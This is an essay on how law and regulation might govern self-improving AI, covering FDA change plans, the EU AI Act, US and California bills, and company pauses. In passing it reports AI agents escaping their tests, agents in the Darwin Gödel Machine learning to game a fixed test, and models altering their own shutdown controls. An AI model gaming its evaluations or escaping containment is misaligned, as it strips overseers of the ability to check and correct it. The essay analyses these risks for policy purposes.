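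Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give the detailed work of regulation to private firms. In their *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government audits them and revokes the licences of those that fail.

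The danger is that companies will hire the most lenient regulator. Nobody has yet run a full market of this kind for AI, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat studied a similar problem. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Private regulators for AI might therefore do better if the government assigned them, but that would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

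A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision, usually with few customers and for a limited time, while the regulator relaxes or clarifies some rules. It is a legal arrangement, unlike the isolated computers, also called sandboxes, on which companies test AI agents. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that firms that entered it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than firms that did not. Investors evidently valued the sandbox, but the study did not measure whether customers were safer. The EU's AI Act will require a sandbox in each member state.

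### Approving changes in advance

The closest working model for regulating software that changes itself comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Normally a maker must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a set of future changes along with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker of a device that needs full approval can then make those changes without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

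The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three documents:

- **A description of the changes.** The maker lists a small number of specific changes, gives the reason for each and says how often updates will come. It also says whether software or people will install them, and whether every device will change in the same way or adapt to its own hospital.
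- **A protocol.** This covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, the installation of updates, and how the maker will inform users and watch for trouble afterwards. The maker must keep the test data separate from the training data.
- **An impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks.

If a change fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not install the change. The FDA also wants tests to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed it to be up to 2 percentage points less accurate. Ten updates could then lower accuracy by 20 points without any of them failing. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the original would keep the total loss to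 2 points.

The FDA gives invented examples of what a plan does and does not cover:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with about the same ability to detect emergencies | Predicting emergencies before they begin |
| Skin lesion analyser | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
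| Ventilator adviser | Better settings for one group of patients | The same improvement, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube checker | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the first example, the maker retrains the monitor to detect emergencies better and finds that the monitor can now also predict them. The maker has to apply again because it wants to advertise this ability. But a self-modifying agent's unplanned abilities matter even if nobody advertises them.

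Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans. Its new version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old version when the lung measurement is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the program's maker. Of the 83 patients who had the disease, the old version identified 34 and the new one 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The plan required the new version to meet the original's accuracy targets and to perform no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original.

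Reusing the same 300 patients is reasonable for a single update. But an agent that tried hundreds of updates against one fixed test would gradually learn to pass it, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Its regulator would therefore need a supply of new tests.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. That would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the two studies probably chose or counted devices differently. The study Eglovitch describes suggests there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. Neither count shows whether patients do better when a device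 has a plan.

The FDA will consider plans for updates that software installs automatically, and it suggests that makers set firm boundaries for them. But it expects each change to be specific enough to test. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold is useful because it finds changes its makers had not thought of, so its plan would have to specify the boundaries and the tests instead of the changes. The plan might list the files the agent may edit, the permissions it may never give itself, the test scores it must maintain, and the version to restore if it fails.

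### The EU's clause on systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after any "substantial modification". According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if its provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must have examined those changes.

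Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description of changes has to be. "The agent may improve its tools" would cover almost any change, so an assessor would learn almost nothing from it. A list of exact changes would be easy to assess but would rule out most self-improvement. Until official standards settle this, Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment whenever retraining alters medically relevant performance recorded in the documents. Applied strictly, this requirement would leave little for the exception to cover, because makers usually retrain a model to change its performance.

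Khan and Saeed also describe changes to a medical product that its provider does not make. Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose model. If that company retrains the model, the chatbot may start to rank patients differently although nobody at the clinic has touched it. They recommend contracts that require notice of such changes, and a return to the last tested version until someone has assessed the new one.

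The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no record of how the clause works.

### Many authorities

A country could give all these powers to one agency or divide them among several. In polycentric governance, several partly independent authorities have overlapping responsibilities and learn from one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied it in communities that share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water.

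Many economists had expected people to ruin shared resources unless the state or a private owner controlled them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed them well for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send no more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count the cows, so cheating was hard to hide. Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for these conditions.

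| Ostrom's condition | Do the most capable AI models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly: few companies can train such models, but anyone can copy a model whose weights are public |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly: countries can write their own, but models cross borders easily |
| Users help to make the rules | Companies do, but most of the people at risk do not |
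| Users or their agents monitor behaviour | Poorly: much of the evidence stays inside companies |
| Penalties that start small and rise | In some places |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Rarely: court cases can take years |
| Higher authorities let users organise | Varies by country |
| Larger systems have several layers of authority | Partly: national and EU bodies overlap, but no world body oversees them all |

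AI meets few of these conditions fully. Also, villagers who overgraze a pasture harm themselves and their neighbours, who can confront them, while a company that releases a dangerous model may harm people on another continent who have no say in what it does. Still, Ostrom argued in 2009 that cities and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, and the same reasoning supports national rules for AI.

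Overlapping authorities are most useful when they check independently. Suppose three regulators examine a model and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they use different tests and evidence, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all rely on the same report from the company, that chance may be close to 30%.

*Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, an August 2026 essay by Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee in the Yale Journal on Regulation, applies Hayek's two claims about knowledge to US agencies. These agencies generally publish a draft rule and invite comments, which helps them collect dispersed knowledge. But comments cannot supply knowledge that does not exist yet, such as how companies will react to the rule. Kiesling and Lee therefore want agencies to act but to treat each rule as provisional, with pilot schemes,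 later evaluations and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. They also argue that differences between authorities can be instructive, and that openness to correction makes rules written by unelected officials more legitimate.

The essay uses charging stations for electric cars as an example. California divides the work between electricity companies and private operators. Florida first let electricity companies build stations at their customers' expense, then changed course in 2024 because of concerns about competition. Texas generally bars electricity companies from owning public stations. Other states can learn from the comparison, though these three differ in many other ways and the policies were not assigned at random. The essay makes a good case for provisional rules but reports no measurements of how well they work.

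### Where adaptation breaks down

A provisional rule improves only if somebody notices when it fails. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days because millions of people were using the model and many complained. A model that behaves well in tests and misbehaves only on rare occasions afterwards gives no such warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), a paper from Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC), recommends continuous monitoring and planning for several possible futures. That would help with failures someone has imagined. Revising a rule afterwards cannot help if nobody survives the failure.

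Officials also need to know what caused a failure before they can change the right rule. Paz warns that regulation may push harm into areas officials watch less closely, so the numbers improve in the regulated area while people suffer elsewhere. He suggests simulating how companies would react to a rule before issuing it. A simulation can expose a loophole, but its results depend on its author's guesses about the companies. Officials would learn more about a self-modifying agent's failure by rerunning saved versions of the agent to find the change that caused it.

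Adaptive rules need more expert staff than fixed ones, because someone has to read each new batch of evidence. Suppose 50 companies each send a regulator a weekly report on changes to their agents, for a total of 2,600 reports a year. If an expert can examine 90 a year properly, the regulator needs 29 experts for this task alone. Currie and colleagues note that many regulators lack the expertise to audit complex AI systems, and the companies they oversee compete for the same people.

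Every review is also a chance to lobby. A large AI company can send lawyers and scientists each time, but a charity that won a strict rule may not be able to afford to defend it every year. McCray and colleagues suspect this is why public-interest groups have not campaigned for regular reviews. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving such groups the same information as the regulator and the same right to take a company to court. All five programmes McCray and colleagues surveyed also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who set the rule. In aviation, for example, Congress made the accident investigators fully independent after the controversy over faulty cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner in 1974.

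A company's incentive to cooperate with a review also depends on what expires if the review is late. If a safety rule expires unless officials renew it, the company gains by delaying the review and withholding evidence. If the company's permission to run a self-modifying agent expires instead, it has a reason to deliver the evidence on time.

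## Can law hold back self-improving AI?

A permit that expires gives a company a reason to hand over evidence, but only if the activity is illegal without a permit. In 2026 lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London proposed laws of this kind for AI, while regulators in Brussels and Washington began to use powers they already had. Such laws set limits on a system without requiring anyone to forecast what it will do, just as police can enforce a speed limit without foreseeing any particular crash. But police need a way to measure speed, and for some of the proposed limits on self-improving AI, nobody outside the companies has the tools to measure compliance.

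### What someone has to measure

A government can cap computing power, require approval before a company trains or releases a model, or forbid certain kinds of self-improvement. Each limit requires different information.

| Limit | What someone must observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Chips, buildings and electricity | Chip makers, power companies, building inspectors |
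| Approval before release | Whether customers can use a new model | Almost anyone |
| Approval before training | Plans for a large training run | The company, the data centre's owner, inspectors on site |
| Ban on AI-led research into new models | What the company's AI systems do all day | Staff, and auditors inside the company |
| Ban on changes to shutdown controls | Edits to particular files and devices | Staff, auditors, automatic logs |

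Computing power is fairly easy to see. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the ban would cover sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts at peak and uses either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

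A rough calculation suggests that 20 megawatts is a sensible figure. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts and in practice performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A 20-megawatt site could then run 10,000 chips and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. But an electricity meter gives the same reading whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a successor. Halting construction would also leave existing data centres free to do either, using methods that keep improving.

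A company can use a new model in its own laboratory for months before releasing it. A rule that applies only at release therefore does not cover those months, when the model may be helping to build the next one.

### Powers that governments already use

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market. According to The Next Web, it can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

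The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the AI agents that had escaped from their tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can act when a company sells a model but may have little power while the company's researchers use it internally.

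The United States has no comparable law, but it acted faster. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

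These events show that a government with a suitable power can remove a model from the market without waiting years for a new law. They also show the drawbacks of improvising. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Companies can't plan for a secret standard, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are protecting the public or favouring a particular company.

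The Federal Trade Commission has used its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Consumer law does not forbid AI self-improvement, but a subpoena can compel a company to produce records that an invited evaluator such as METR can only request.

### What the bills would ban

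In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest of the American bills. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

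It is hard to say whether today's best models meet the first definition, and both sides in a prosecution could cite evidence. Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, but none of the six recent models that Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees on any task.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six such traits and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes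 others, including deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions. Read literally, the self-modification trait covers the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Reason points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. That may not trouble them, since they want to pause advanced AI anyway. The objection to the penalties is more serious. The criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, yet few people could say with confidence which of a system's traits "could lead to" something that does not yet exist.

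Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. But regulators of medicines and aircraft also act before anyone is hurt. Those regulators have tests with stated pass marks, which this bill lacks. The sponsors would leave such rules to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would review companies' plans before development and approve advanced systems before public deployment. Advanced development would stop until the rules existed.

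Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill faces long odds in Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny" bill against recursive self-improvement alone, thinking it might win some Republican votes. He pointed to the larger bill as a guide to how the ban would work, but according to *Reason*, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition.

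The companies don't agree on a definition either. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. In it, the computer scientist John Thickstun says developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban using the broad definition would therefore stop most of the industry, while companies could easily avoid a narrower ban by having a person approve every experiment an AI proposed, perhaps after only a few seconds of review.

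Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is more precise about shutdown controls. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. It would ban recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place and an agency approves. The same ban would apply to a model that, on its own, rewrites its "core objectives" or alters the controls that contain it or shut it down. Recursive self-improvement is as hard to define here as in the Sanders-Casar bill, and nobody can point to a language model's "core objectives" in its weights. But a change to a shutdown control is a definite event, and engineers can list the files and devices involved, lock them, and log any attempt to alter them.

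Khanna also proposes a new agency to license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties.

The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). An inspector could check this by ordering a drill, but someone would still have to decide when to use the switch.

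### California's cap

On 7 December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit self-improving AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the companies would report on safety every month, with independent verification. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), apparently about the same package, mentions a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

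A quarterly adjustment is much faster than the EU's procedure, and an agency can make it without a new law. But a cap on the share of computing power a company may use for self-improvement lets the permitted amount grow with the company's total. If the cap is 20% and the total triples in a year, the permitted amount triples too. To hold it steady, the state would have to lower the percentage by about 24% every quarter, to under 7% by the end of the year.

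Somebody would also have to decide which jobs count. Training a successor obviously does, but a test that finds a fault in a model may help engineers make it both safer and more capable. Companies would have a reason to label doubtful jobs as safety work, so the verifiers would need to examine each job as well as the totals.

| Proposal | What it restricts or requires | What an inspector would have to establish |
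|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | That a system has a listed trait |
| Khanna | Recursive self-improvement and changes to a model's own controls | That the model made the change on its own |
| Lieu and Moran | A way to slow or stop powerful systems | That the switch works |
| Bonta and Becker | The share of computing power used for self-improvement | Which jobs count as self-improvement |

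### For and against a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that the usual method of regulation, waiting for failures and correcting them, may not work on a system cleverer than its overseers. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies continue if their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. Some of those companies' employees agree. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

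In Britain, too, some lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes one calling it a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

A second group would allow AI research to continue but restrict the use of AI to improve AI. It includes Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also urged such a limit. Brakel wanted binding independent oversight and opposed any law that would shield the companies from liability.

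Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a legal limit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation on 30 November. They include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and "a speed limit to prevent full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). But Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases this view on his belief that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

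His critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that good choices will be enough in the time available. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If China proved determined to race, the group would have them resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. In July, the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

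People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily support a ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban by one country. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants an AI agency.

President Trump opposes any international control. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. A ban could also delay new medicines and other benefits, and the people who went without them would never know what they had missed. Casar says his bill would still allow medical breakthroughs because it would not pause all AI systems. Its effect on medicine depends on whether the most useful systems in that field have any of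 the six traits, and a model that is good at biological research may well be good at AI research too.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people can learn to control very capable AI without building it. If they can, a pause gives researchers time to do so. If they can't, a pause delays both the danger and learning how to control it, although it still gives governments time to set up inspections. Neither side has decisive evidence, so a temporary limit with a stated test for lifting it is easier to defend than a permanent ban or no limit.

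### A six-week delay

Some AI companies say they want to be able to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central claim is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the statement and linked it to its own research on recursive self-improvement.

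In November Anthropic used that option in a small way. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

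Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the model that begins training in January can use methods that were not ready in November. The forecasters want a far longer pause, and nobody can check their estimate against what would have happened if training had begun on time. Six weeks of security work could also be valuable even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

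As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. The company would then spend 14 days on work that the new model would have let it finish in 9.3, so the wait sets it back less than five days. That is a small delay, and it gives testers two weeks to find faults before the model can influence its successor. But two weeks is a short time to find a fault that appears only in long use.

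A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

Each company would lose less by slowing down together than alone, but a joint slowdown could break competition law. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most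 of the experts who answered its question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Public statements in favour of caution are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit may still discourage companies from discussing a coordinated delay, the only kind that would not hand the lead to a rival. Legislation could solve this problem, because companies that slow down to comply with the same law are not making a deal with one another.

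### Secret use and open weights

A company could try to evade a limit on self-improvement by using its best model only internally. The Sanders-Casar bill covers internal deployment, but enforcing it would require inspectors inside the laboratories. According to Brakel, Amodei and Altman, whose own companies would be inspected, both proposed on-site inspectors in September.

Inspectors would be looking for repeated violations, which are easier to find than a single one. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every experiment that an AI system proposes, and a company breaks this rule in 1% of the jobs on its computers. An inspector who examines 300 jobs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). Sampling works only if the records are complete and the inspector chooses the sample. METR could not insist on either condition at Anthropic, which dropped one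 planned check midway. Khanna's auditors, by contrast, would report directly to a federal agency.

Electricity bills could help show whether records are complete. If the logged jobs explain only 80% of a data centre's power use, the company has to account for the rest. This comparison would miss work at undeclared sites, so officials would also need to know where large numbers of chips go after they are sold. Employees are another source of information. The threat of prison may lead an engineer to refuse to disable a safeguard, but it also gives anyone who has already disabled one a strong reason to hide it.

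Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, remove its safeguards and connect it to a scaffold that the model can rewrite. The Sanders-Casar ban on possession would in principle apply to everyone who had downloaded a model with a forbidden trait. To enforce it, officials would have to search private computers, and that surveillance could do more harm than many of the models.

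A law is more likely to hold back AI that improves itself by training a new frontier model, since that still takes a large data centre. Rewriting a scaffold takes so little equipment that officials would rarely notice it. Officials could still usefully concentrate on large companies, because the most capable systems are likely to appear there first. But this focus becomes less useful as open models improve. If open models trail the leaders by a year, limiting only the leaders gives society about a year's warning before everyone can run similar systems.

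### Countries that signed and countries that did not

National limits also become less effective if the work moves abroad or a rival country pulls ahead. In September 2026 a group of leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders insisted on human control but did not mention self-improvement, so Brakel responded by asking for more.

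Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, signed the call for frontier AI control that the Dutch government published. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The companies that train the most capable models are mainly American and Chinese, so the signatories can't control what most of them do in their home countries. They can set conditions for selling in their own markets, as the EU does. The Netherlands also has unusual influence because the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

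France joined Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain in signing a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies also signed. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also accept independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. Google and Meta did not sign that day. Common tests would make it easier for one country to rely on another's inspectors, but the declaration depends on its signatories to carry it out.

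The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

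An incident channel is useful even between rivals, because neither wants to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack. A limit on self-improvement would require much more trust or much better inspection. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable models while the United States is nine months ahead, and China secretly continues at its usual speed. China would catch up in nine months, or in four and a half if AI doubled the speed of its research. Inspectors who needed three months to detect the work would leave time to respond at either speed, but inspectors who needed six would be too late at the faster one. China would have no such margin if the United States cheated, because the American lead would grow from the first day.

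Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the two countries. The hardware would have to show whether chips were training a forbidden model without revealing what else they were running. Each government would also have to trust hardware that the other had strong reasons to tamper with.
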